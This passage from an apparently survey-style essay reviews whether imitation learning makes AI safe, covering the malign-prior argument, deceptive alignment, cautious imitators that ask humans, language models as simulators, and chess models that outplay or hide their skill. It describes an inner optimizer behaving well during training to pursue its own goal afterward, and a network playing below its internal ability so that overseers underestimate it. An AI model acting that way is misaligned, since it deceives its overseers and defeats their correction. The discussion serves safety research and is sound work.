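Cohen replied that a Bayesian predictor would reject the powerful planner almost at once. Let $H_g$ be the hypothesis that the people in the recordings are superhuman planners pursuing some goal $g$. Such planners would be taking over the world, and the people in the recordings aren't, so the predictor drops $H_g$ whatever the goal is. Simplicity gives the hypothesis only a brief advantage. Suppose it starts with a million times the weight of an accurate description, but typically gives the recorded actions a probability of 0.5 where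 the accurate description gives 0.9. After $n$ actions, the ratio of their weights is

$$10^6 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^n$$

which falls below 1 after 24 actions.

Krueger called this a very good argument, but he had been imagining a deep neural network, which he thought might learn in jumps. It could learn to plan in general before learning the shortcuts and restrictions that make planning human, and it would be dangerous in between. If developers run the network only after training has finished, the danger remains only if the network is still a dangerous planner at the end of training, which requires a further argument.

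Cohen and Hutter later added that a learner has to explain all of its data, so a model that acts like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would be needlessly complicated. They also think Krueger's argument confuses two kinds of competence. Somebody who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is competent in the ordinary sense, but no author has ever taken over the world first to be certain of getting the wording right, so anyone who did would be easy to tell apart from real authors.

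These replies are convincing about a planner whose everyday decisions look superhuman. They are less convincing about an imitator that plans roughly as well as a person but lacks some restraint the recordings never tested. A person who would seize power if success were nearly certain and another who never would might behave identically throughout an office career. Cohen answered in 2019 that moderate errors about human values shouldn't be disastrous in an imitator. Complete indifference to human life would be an enormous error in a model of a person, and the operators would still control what the imitators worked on and what they gained from it.

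### A hypothesis with agents inside it

Cohen's reply to Krueger relies on a Bayesian predictor, and in 2016 Christiano had described a way for the ideal version, which considers every possible program and favors short ones, to go wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A short program can specify the laws of a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Those beings may realize that somebody in another universe could be using this kind of predictor to make important decisions.
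3. They arrange for their universe's output to look like data from such a place. By varying what they send, they may happen to match exactly what the predictor has seen.
4. The program that describes their universe has then predicted everything correctly, so the predictor takes it seriously.
5. At an important moment the beings send something different, and the predictor repeats it. If the predictor was imitating a person at a keyboard, the result might be instructions for building an AI that serves the beings.

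Christiano thought it plausible that hypotheses of this kind have more than a millionth or a billionth of the starting weight, which is a large share for a predictor that considers every possible program.

Cohen and Hutter compare this hypothesis with a simpler one. Suppose the beings choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to influence, and happen to choose human behavior on Earth. A program could make the same random choice directly, without any beings. Let $k$ be the number of bits needed to pick out Earth, and the right place on it, from all such worlds. Let $u$ be the bits needed to describe the beings' universe and their decision to send the data, and $v$ the bits needed to define "important and easy to influence" directly. The two explanations have lengths

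$$\text{with beings: } u + k \qquad\qquad \text{without: } v + k$$

The beings have no advantage on $k$, because they also have to find Earth. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the dispute is about whether $u$ is smaller than $v$. Cohen and Hutter think $u$ is larger, because the beings would have to settle on the same definition and also decide to act on it. Acting on it would use some of their resources, and they couldn't check whether it had worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if $u$ were smaller, people should believe that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding them their experiences.

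In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who had been skeptical of the argument, gave a reason to resist that last step. People know that they reason with brains that are part of the world. The ideal predictor doesn't start with the assumption that it runs on a computer, so its data might as easily come from the middle of a star. A hypothesis about beings who care only about decision-makers narrows down the data's source with little added complexity, so the predictor may assign it a higher probability than a person should.

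Wyeth still guessed that the ideal predictor isn't dangerous in practice, because the danger depends on many conditions. The beings' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and allow enormous amounts of computation. The beings have to care a great deal about influencing universes they will never see, and they may have to coordinate with rivals trying to do the same. The hypothesis also loses weight each time it predicts an intervention that doesn't happen.

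The argument is even weaker for a real imitator, which would not have enough computing power to simulate the history of a universe every time it predicted a keystroke. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build. It does show that a predictor would not automatically be safe even with unlimited computing power.

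### An inner optimizer that behaves well during training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a danger in 2019 that doesn't require an ideal predictor. They called it deceptive alignment, and their examples concerned reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter restate it for a neural network that developers train to imitate people:

1. Training produces an inner optimizer with a goal of its own.
2. The inner optimizer's model of the world includes the fact that it is part of a program on a computer, that training changes the program whenever its output is unlike a human's, and that training will end.
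3. During training it outputs what a human would do, so that training leaves its goal alone.
4. After training it pursues the goal.

This network and an honest imitator have the same log-loss during training because they give the same answers. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that deceptive alignment might happen, not that training is more likely to produce it than honest imitation.

Cohen and Hutter's main objection to step 2 is that the inner optimizer has no use for such a model. The optimizer exists only because it helps the network predict people. That may require knowing a lot about the world, but it doesn't require representing its own choices as affecting anything beyond the present calculation. A model in which those choices have no later effects is simpler and fits everything the optimizer has encountered. The objection is most plausible when developers train the imitator on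 a fixed set of recordings. If the imitator acts while it learns, as it does with DAgger, its outputs visibly affect what it encounters next, and a model that includes those effects becomes more useful.

In answer to step 3, they argue that some part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and that the inner optimizer's only contribution during training is to let that answer through. "A rock could do that," they write. They therefore expect training to replace the inner optimizer with something that always lets the answer through, or to reuse its parameters for better predictions. They compare it to a network that has learned to recognize both images and music, and that gradually loses its ability to recognize music if developers go on training it with images alone.

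They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. A further difficulty is that gradient descent changes a parameter only if a small change in it would alter the loss. If the inner optimizer always lets the human answer through, and would still do so after any small change to its parameters, the loss creates little pressure to remove it. The music example works because the two skills compete for the same parameters, which they may not do in a large network.

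### Attention, simulated plans and stories

In a related argument from 2008, Yudkowsky said that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, and does so in order to predict accurately. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part that directs the predictor's attention might try to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply, as they do to deceptive alignment, that this part need only model how its choices affect the calculation. Prediction is also a very short-term goal, since nothing that happens after the answer is complete can make it more accurate.

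In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous inside the simulation. For example, an imitator might simulate someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money. The simulation produces a plan in memory, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. The imitator may send them if the person would have, in which case it is carrying out a human plan.

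The remaining argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern, who considered it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In the story, an imitator of human text begins to treat its own recent output as the early life of a superintelligence, predicts how such a story would continue, and acts it out. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if somebody set it up deliberately. Even then, they argue, the imitator would be copying a human author, and authors don't know how to take over the world, so a novelist whose keyboard was connected to the internet could not do it by typing such a story. This reply assumes that the imitator is no more capable than a human. It is less secure for a model trained on the writing of millions of people, which might combine what they know into a plan that no single author could write. Text prediction may also not be limited to human ability.

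### Acting only as far as every plausible model agrees

Several of these replies depend on which explanation of human behavior a learner happens to favor. The cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2021, depends on this much less. It keeps many models of the human and goes through the same steps before every action:

1. It weights each model by its starting weight multiplied by the probability that the model gave to everything the human has chosen so far.
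2. It ranks the models and makes a shortlist. A model gets onto the list if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designers choose.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The machine uses the remainder, $\theta$, as the probability of asking the human to choose instead.

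Here is an invented example with two models of a driver on the shortlist:

| | Brake | Turn | Accelerate | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 39% | 1% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

If model 1 is true, the imitator will never accelerate, even if model 2 has nearly all the weight. The same rule restrains a hypothesis like Christiano's. When the beings in that hypothesis finally change their output, it no longer matches the true model's prediction, so the imitator asks the human, and the answer is evidence against the hypothesis.

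Let $w$ be the starting weight of the true model and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, the expected total of its cubes over the machine's whole life is limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The machine may never stop asking questions, but it has to ask them less and less often. For example, $\theta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ from the first step on would satisfy a limit of this kind, and the machine would then ask about 2,000 questions in its first million decisions.

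The true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million, that probability is at least 99 percent. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator safer, but the limit on the number of questions grows with the cube of $1/\alpha$.

The guarantee about harm combines these results. As long as the true model is on the shortlist, each action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as it would be with the human in charge, counting the times when the human chooses it. These factors multiply over time, and the limit on asking restricts how large their product can get. Suppose a harmful event would have probability $p$ during the first $t$ steps with the human in charge. With the imitator in charge, the probability that it happens while the true model is still on the shortlist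 is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

The chance that the true model ever drops off the shortlist adds at most $\alpha/w$ to the total.

This upper bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. It falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only when $p$ is smaller than roughly $e^{-(t^2 s)^{1/3}}$. The bound therefore gives almost no protection against things the human would do very rarely, though it does protect against things the human would never do.

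In a small simulation, the method did much better than its guarantee. The simulation has a travel agency employee choose restaurants for three fussy clients, deciding each time whether the restaurant should have features such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. A client leaves if the choices stop looking like the employee's, and a client who always wants a star leaves the first time one is missing. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee, with $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem would have given a meaningful limit only for events less likely than one in a number with more than $10^{19}$ digits.

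The guarantee requires the true model of the human to be among the machine's models from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly. The designers also have to set $\alpha$ well below the true model's starting weight without knowing what that weight is. The limit on harm assumes that the world responds the same way whoever chose the action, but clients might respond differently if they discover that they are writing to a machine. Finally, waiting for the human's answers would remove much of the speed that Cohen wanted from imitators in 2019.

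Developers don't yet have a practical way to use the method at the scale of a language model. They could approximate it by running several neural networks and consulting a person whenever the networks' outputs differ. Similar experiments have made imitation more robust in tasks that can restart after a failure. But if all the networks make the same mistake, their outputs will match and the system will act on the mistake without consulting anyone.

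### Imitation alone, and imitation that keeps learning

Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict AI that plans over the long term, but not to place the same burdens on imitation learners. Their argument covers a system only while it learns solely by imitation. It doesn't cover using an imitator to restrain a reinforcement learner, which Cohen and colleagues consider less safe than imitation alone.

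Wyeth agrees that imitation is the right direction but suspects that imitation with very large neural networks isn't safe by default. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he borrows Yudkowsky's image of an alien actress who has to be smarter than the person she plays. Simulating a person once gives only one example of what they might do. To score well on the log-loss, a network has to assign accurate probabilities to the person's actions, and estimating those by simulation could take thousands of runs. Training may therefore favor a process that reasons about the person from outside and is more capable than the person. He says such a process wouldn't necessarily have long-term goals, but he wouldn't count on it to keep acting like the person in new situations.

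His remedy relies on a single run being enough when a person's next action is certain. He would give the network recordings of the person's brain as input, which makes the next action much easier to predict. The recordings would gradually get older during training so that the network couldn't simply read off a decision the person had already made. He would also train the network from scratch instead of starting with a large existing model, so that any failure would be unlikely to involve something far smarter than a person. He expects the result to be much less efficient than ordinary AI.

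Wyeth considers imitation worth the trouble because an imitator needs only a detailed model of its user. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* (2025), he argues that any other aligned AI needs such a model and also has to care about what it describes. An imitator doesn't have to meet that second requirement, because running the model pursues the user's values in the way the user would.

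Steven Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026) that a network can't acquire an essential human ability, to keep learning for weeks and years, by imitating people. If developers add a program that goes on training the network as it works, the new learning comes from that program and not from imitation. A similar objection came up in the discussion of Wyeth's plan. If a network learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts, and then goes on learning by reinforcement from its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Wyeth replied that he wanted better imitation over longer periods, so that the copy would learn new things the way the person does. Nobody has yet built an imitator that does this over months or years.

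## Language model pretraining seen as imitation of people, 2019 to 2023

The first large-scale imitator of people came out of language modeling, the practice of training a program to predict text, which engineers had developed for reasons other than safety. In 1951, Claude Shannon described predicting the next letter from short runs of letters, as Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) recounts. As late as 2016, Google researchers justified better language models mainly by their use in tasks such as speech recognition and translation. Between 2019 and 2023, several people noticed that these models did much of what Christiano had described in 2015, and drew very different conclusions about safety.

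### Next-word prediction as behavioral cloning

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training minimizes the same log-loss as behavioral cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the document's actual next token as the action. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. A program generates text with it by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

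Christiano's copycat had one user, whereas the authors of web text number in the millions and contradict one another. If $s$ is the text so far and $i$ stands for an author, an ideal predictor gives the next token $a$ the probability

$$P(a\mid s) = \sum_i P(i \mid s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $P(i\mid s)$ is the probability that author $i$ wrote the text so far, $s$. A document that opens like a chemistry lesson gives chemistry teachers more weight, so whoever writes the opening, or prompt, partly chooses whom the model imitates. But the 2015 argument relied on the imitator being as trustworthy as its user, and this sum includes authors nobody can vouch for.

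The data also differs, because recordings of a copycat's user would show the person at work, while most web text is finished writing that shows little of the drafting and calculation behind it. Authors also know things that aren't in the text. A chemist who reports a measurement has seen the instrument, but the model has only the words that come before the number. The best it can do is spread its probability over plausible readings, and a program that samples one will state it as though somebody had measured it. This is the problem of the robot without a radio at the blind junction, and it means even an excellent imitation of well-informed writers will contain invented facts.

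When a base model writes several paragraphs, it soon predicts from its own text instead of a person's. It can then drift into situations its training didn't cover, as a car trained to imitate human drivers can once it leaves the middle of the road.

### Early readings of GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its developers suggested that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks that people demonstrate in their writing, because doing so would help it predict what comes next. They could get a summary, for example, by adding "TL;DR:" after an article. Their main safety concern was that people might misuse the model to mass-produce misleading text, and they held back the full version until November.

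*Implications of GPT-2*, a short LessWrong post by Gurkenglas from the same year, connected GPT-2 to imitation as a safety method. It imagined a successor that could write one side of a conversation well enough to pass for a person. Developers could then use the model to play every member of an HCH tree of AI safety researchers. Gurkenglas called this "a source of superintelligence that doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers". The proposal needs a model that can imitate a competent researcher, which is much harder than sounding like one for a few minutes.

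GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than 100 times as many parameters. Gwern Branwen, who had proposed training on brain recordings two years earlier, argued that a model improves at first by learning spelling and grammar, but that further improvement depends on getting facts, reasoning and people's intentions right. On this view, prediction alone might lead to very general intelligence as models grew. This alarmed Branwen, because powerful AI could then arrive through scale alone, without any new insight into how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers observed that GPT-3 didn't seem to have goals of its own beyond completing text, and compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents".

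Researchers at Anthropic treated imitation as a baseline to improve on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) put examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in the prompt and let the model continue in the same manner. This improved behavior on a range of alignment tests, especially in larger models. They also found that models trained to rank answers by quality did much better than models trained only to imitate good answers, except when answers were simply right or wrong, where the two methods performed about equally. The results suggested that imitation was an easy and useful start, but gave developers a reason to go beyond it.

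### Simulators and the characters they produce

*Simulators*, by a writer at Conjecture who used the name janus, appeared in September 2022. It identifies Christiano's mimicry with behavioral cloning and accepts that GPT models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, are a case of it. But janus thought the label suggested a copy of one person, limited to that person's abilities, and wrote instead that "it is the behavior of a universe that is cloned". Most prompts that people give a model never occur in its training data, but it can still continue them sensibly because it has learned general patterns behind the text.

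janus compared the trained network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person and a rock, and they don't favor the person's plans. The network is the simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. In a crime story, the thief may plan carefully and lie well, but the network will continue just as readily with the arrest. janus concluded that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own power.

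An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reason to make future text more predictable, to improve itself and to resist being switched off. Pretraining doesn't encourage any of this, because the model learns from a fixed collection of text and its outputs don't affect what it sees next. This argument applies only to a network that has actually learned to predict, so it doesn't address the possibility of an inner optimizer. It also doesn't show that the simulacra would be safe if someone gave the model a way to act, such as an email account.

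The same view explains why a base model is not a reliable source of answers. It is trained to predict what people write, so if people usually get a question wrong, the best prediction is the wrong answer.

### A model that infers its author

Andreas, a researcher at MIT, ran a small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) to test whether a predictor learns about the people who wrote a text. The experiment used an invented encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, whose type is not given.

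A small network trained on 10,000 of these articles wrote new ones that were mostly coherent. Every statement fitted type A in 31 percent of them and type B in 33 percent, and the remaining 36 percent were a mixture that only type O would write. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. Andreas then started the network in the average state for type A articles, and 89 percent of its output fitted type A.

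The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but it could imitate somebody who did. Andreas argued that real language models sometimes imitate authors' beliefs and goals in the same way, though less cleanly, and proposed using the models as components of systems that communicate with a purpose. He drew no conclusion about catastrophic risk. The paper matters to the safety argument because the choice of whom to imitate is a variable inside the network, which a prompt can set well or badly. Real authors are also much harder to tell apart than three types of author who recite lists.

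### Conditioning on the author one wants

If a prompt selects an author, developers might try to select a trustworthy one. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treated large language models as predictors of the world and asked how to choose what to condition a prediction on so that the output is useful and safe. For example, someone might ask for the paper that a careful alignment researcher would write after several more years of work.

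Their chief worry was that an accurate predictor might expect an AI to have written the text. The danger grows with the quality the user asks for. In an invented example, suppose people write 99 percent of the papers in a field and AI systems write the rest. One human paper in a million contains a certain kind of breakthrough, compared with one AI paper in a thousand. For a paper that contains such a breakthrough,

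$$P(\text{AI wrote it}) = \frac{0.01 \times 10^{-3}}{0.01 \times 10^{-3} + 0.99 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.91$$

The user wanted the model to imitate an unusually good human researcher, but nine times in ten it imitates an AI whose goals nobody has checked. If that AI would have hidden something harmful in its paper, an accurate prediction of the paper would also contain it.

Hubinger and colleagues thought careful conditioning could often keep a model predicting humans. They considered this the safest known way to get abilities at or slightly above human level from language models, partly because accurate prediction is a simple objective and so less likely to produce an inner optimizer with a different aim. The word "slightly" matters because a prompt that asks for work no person could do gives the model strong evidence that no person did it.

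### Predicting can be harder than writing

These proposals assume that a base model's abilities have something to do with those of the people it imitates. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, attacked that assumption. His main example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Here is one such line, with small numbers:

$$8633,\ 89,\ 97$$

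The person who wrote 8633 followed by its prime factors could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, which takes a minute on paper. A language model is given 8633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. If it can't, and knows only that a two-digit prime comes next, the best it can do is give each of the 21 candidates an equal probability, for a loss of $\ln 21$, or about 3.0. A model that can factor has a loss near zero. With 300-digit primes, the loss without factoring is about 684. Nobody has a practical way to factor a typical product of two such primes, although a laptop can generate one in a moment.

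A program that only had to produce a convincing line could choose its own primes, as the author did. Arthur has this easier task in Christiano's three-player game, because Eva only judges whether his work looks like Hugh's. Log-loss instead measures how much probability a model gives to the exact line the author wrote.

Yudkowsky gave several less artificial cases in which predicting text is harder than producing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and predicting that section may require understanding nature better than the experimenters did. An author may spend days polishing a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. A person can make up nonsense words by saying whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to work out which words those will be.

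A person who makes an arithmetic error doesn't expect it, but a good predictor has to predict which error that person is likely to make. Yudkowsky's actress can reproduce these errors without being prone to them. He concluded that human-sounding output is poor evidence of human-like thinking, since the model is solving a different and harder problem. This removes much of the reassurance that imitation had offered, which depended on the copy being a familiar kind of mind.

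Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that log-loss continues to reward improvement beyond human level, but some thought Yudkowsky had claimed more than this. One reviewer pointed out that his argument concerns only what training rewards, although the title makes a claim about what GPT models are. Another objected to his statement that the training task is harder than being a human, because people also face tasks without an upper limit, such as predicting what they will see next, so the comparison makes sense only for a stated level of performance on each task. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant only that parts of the prediction task demand more than human ability. In a copy of the discussion at *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, another reader replied that people use "GPT" for two things, one of which is properly called a simulator.

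Training doesn't necessarily produce every ability it rewards. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT models would not learn to factor large numbers. Text that lists large numbers with their prime factors is rare, and a network can reduce its average loss much more easily by getting better at ordinary prose.

Christiano had put a similar question to Yudkowsky in 2022. Yudkowsky had written that a system trained to imitate human thought would, in the limit, become a powerful optimizer that works out how to imitate people. Christiano agreed that this was possible and distinguished it from the opposite case, in which a system optimizes only because it is imitating people who optimize. He thought existing language models looked like this second case, which he called "imitation upstream of optimization", because it was much easier to get one to solve a problem by having it continue a person's reasoning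 than by constructing a text that it could predict only by finding the solution. He counted each more capable model that still worked this way as weak evidence that the shift to the first case would come later than Yudkowsky expected.

One participant replied that the change should come when models begin to infer how people behave from knowledge of the wider world, such as how human brains evolved. The participant couldn't turn this into a concrete test, so the prediction is hard to check against later models. Christiano's observation of how models behaved in 2022 can't rule out a change at greater scale, but it was more direct evidence about the systems that existed then.

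### People and language models guess the next word

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) addressed a part of the dispute that could be measured directly, namely how well people do at the task on which language models train. An earlier estimate, in a 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro, put people well ahead of GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the human figure after tracing it to other researchers, who had extrapolated far beyond their data from ratings of how natural sentences sounded.

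In one experiment, a website showed players a passage from the web one token at a time. At each step, the player guessed the next token and then saw the right one. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

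Language models split some words in unfamiliar places, which puts people at a disadvantage. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably, though it isn't clear how much of the change came from excluding the unfamiliar splits.

Their second experiment was closer to the training objective, which scores a whole set of probabilities and not just the top guess. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so each player saw a passage with two possible continuations, one real and one from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), and gave odds on which was real. From 1,640 such judgments, the researchers estimated that people predict worse than GPT-2 small. This estimate is less reliable than the first experiment's result, because some players found the scoring confusing and people are generally bad at giving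 precise odds.

So human ability is not a ceiling on prediction itself, and small models had already passed it by 2019. People still wrote far more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explained that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must assign accurate probabilities to every possible continuation, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that this advantage doesn't show that they plan well. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that prediction and imitation are different skills. It also weakens the alarming reading of that claim, because GPT-2 outperformed people at prediction but not at anything that would make it dangerous.

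### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

The ceiling on ability applies to what an imitator does rather than how well it predicts. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the point that human performance is not an upper bound for these models. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess, where skill has a standard numerical rating.

Three networks of 50 million parameters each learned to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. None was given a board, the rules or any evaluation of a move. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

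The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses from the model's probabilities. At temperature $\tau$, the program picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}$. A temperature of 1 reproduces the model's probabilities, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the program almost always picks the most likely action. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating between about 1450 and 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500, so both were stronger than any player they had learned from. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from.

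Zhang and colleagues proved that exact copying can't have this effect in their setting. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally in every position, and $R(f_i)$ is how well player $i$ does on average. A perfect imitator of the whole group plays each move as often as the group does, so its average result is

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote. If weak players make different mistakes, each mistake gets only a few votes and the good move wins. In the invented positions below, players find the best move 40 percent of the time. They either spread their errors evenly over three bad moves, or choose one tempting bad move 45 percent of the time and a second bad move 15 percent of the time.

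| Temperature | Best move, errors scattered | Best move, errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 38% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote is therefore only as good as the group's most common choice. It corrects carelessness and makes a popular misconception universal.

In games against Stockfish's lowest level, cutting the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The change added only about 2 percentage points to the average chance of winning, but more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from avoiding blunders in a few critical positions.

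Zhang and colleagues suggested that the 1500 network failed because the players it learned from were too alike. Players rated 1000 may resemble 1500 players who make random mistakes, but the same isn't true of 1500 players compared with 2000 players. Their measurements of the games fit this explanation, since players' choices in common positions varied less in the stronger groups. Another possibility is that a small network that isn't given the board position couldn't get much beyond 1500 whatever games it was trained on. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

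Low temperature has a safety advantage over ordinary imitation. An imitator that would do something terrible once in a thousand decisions will never do it if it always takes the most likely action, provided the terrible action is never the most likely. But the agent is then no longer imitating people over a whole task. In the table's scattered case, the best move becomes 2.5 times as likely as it is among the players, so a run of forty such moves becomes about 8 quadrillion times as likely. The same kind of increase can happen to a long plan when an agent quantilizes each step. A game made up entirely of popular moves may be one that none of the players would have produced.

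Zhang and colleagues warned against reading the result as evidence of superintelligence. Removing mistakes doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Combining what different people know

The voting argument assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation. On the web, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, showed that this alone can lift an imitator above its sources. For two authors $a$ and $b$, write $r_a(x)$ for how well $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ for the share of the text on $x$ that $a$ writes. For the imitator to beat both authors, it must be the case that

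$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

For an imitator to outperform the people it imitates, they must tend to write more about what they know better. Suppose two authors specialize in different fields. Each is right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's, and writes 90 percent of their text in their own field. An exact imitator is right $0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.3 = 84$ percent of the time in both fields, while each author is right 60 percent of the time averaged across the two fields. The imitator therefore exceeds the human-level ceiling without any change of temperature.

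Abreu and colleagues studied this and two related effects using invented facts about fictional people and places, which GPT-2, a small model, could not have seen before. In the voting case, each simulated expert was right about a random 20 percent of the facts and wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts got more than 80 percent right at temperature 0, but close to the experts' 20 percent at temperature 1. The experts' errors were independent by design, but real people's errors seldom are.

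The remaining effect is the most relevant to danger. One expert may know that a certain woman founded a company, and another may know which city the company is based in. Neither expert could say where the woman's company is based, but a model might if it learns the general rule for linking facts instead of memorizing answers. This is a simple version of the worry that an imitator might combine many authors' knowledge into a dangerous plan. Linking two stated facts is a very small step towards such a plan, and averaging out mistakes would not produce one at all.

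### Strong knowledge behind weak play

In *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues looked for something like Yudkowsky's actress inside Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human chess players of a given rating. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones, then changed only the rating for each position.

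They first tested whether the network's internal state holds less information about the board when it predicts a weak player's moves. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from that state. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate, and the accuracy hardly changed with the player's rating. The information was still present when the network predicted a blunder that ignored it.

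Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move and contains 8.2 percent of the network's parameters. For players rated below 1200, the share of best moves in new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. So when the network imitated a weak player, it played much worse than its internal state could support, which Yudkowsky had argued was possible. An overseer who judged the network by its moves at that rating would badly underestimate its ability.

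Maia-2's hidden strength was still human strength, however. The model learned to predict players at every level, so it unsurprisingly retains what it needs to predict the good ones. The researchers also chose positions in which it already predicted the best move at high ratings, and trained the new layers to give those same moves. The result shows that an imitator can be more capable than the person it is currently imitating, but doesn't show that it can be more capable than everyone in its data.

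Other chess results suggest that copying people stops improving a network's play well before the limit of what a network can do. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network of 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. When it always played the most likely legal move, the network scored 1837 against a version of Stockfish with limited strength. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised the score by only 53 points, to 1890. These scores are on an engine's scale, so they don't show whether the network was better than the people it copied.

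Badanin contrasts this with a network of 270 million parameters that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves and reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess, also without searching ahead. The two rating scales differ, but probably not by a thousand points. An engine's evaluations include how good the alternative moves were, which can't be learned from seeing only the move a person chose. Imitation may well make a chess network somewhat better than the players it imitates, but the much larger gains came from training on a direct measure of which moves are good.

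## Two redesigns: machines that reason as people do, and predictors that do not act

The chess network Maia-2 shows that we cannot always reliably infer how an imitator works internally from its outputs. Two groups have responded to this problem in opposite ways. Conjecture, the company that published *Simulators*, wanted machines to copy how people reason as well as what they produce. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues concluded that imitating people is itself dangerous, and proposed a system that explains and predicts without acting.

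### Reasoning that people can follow

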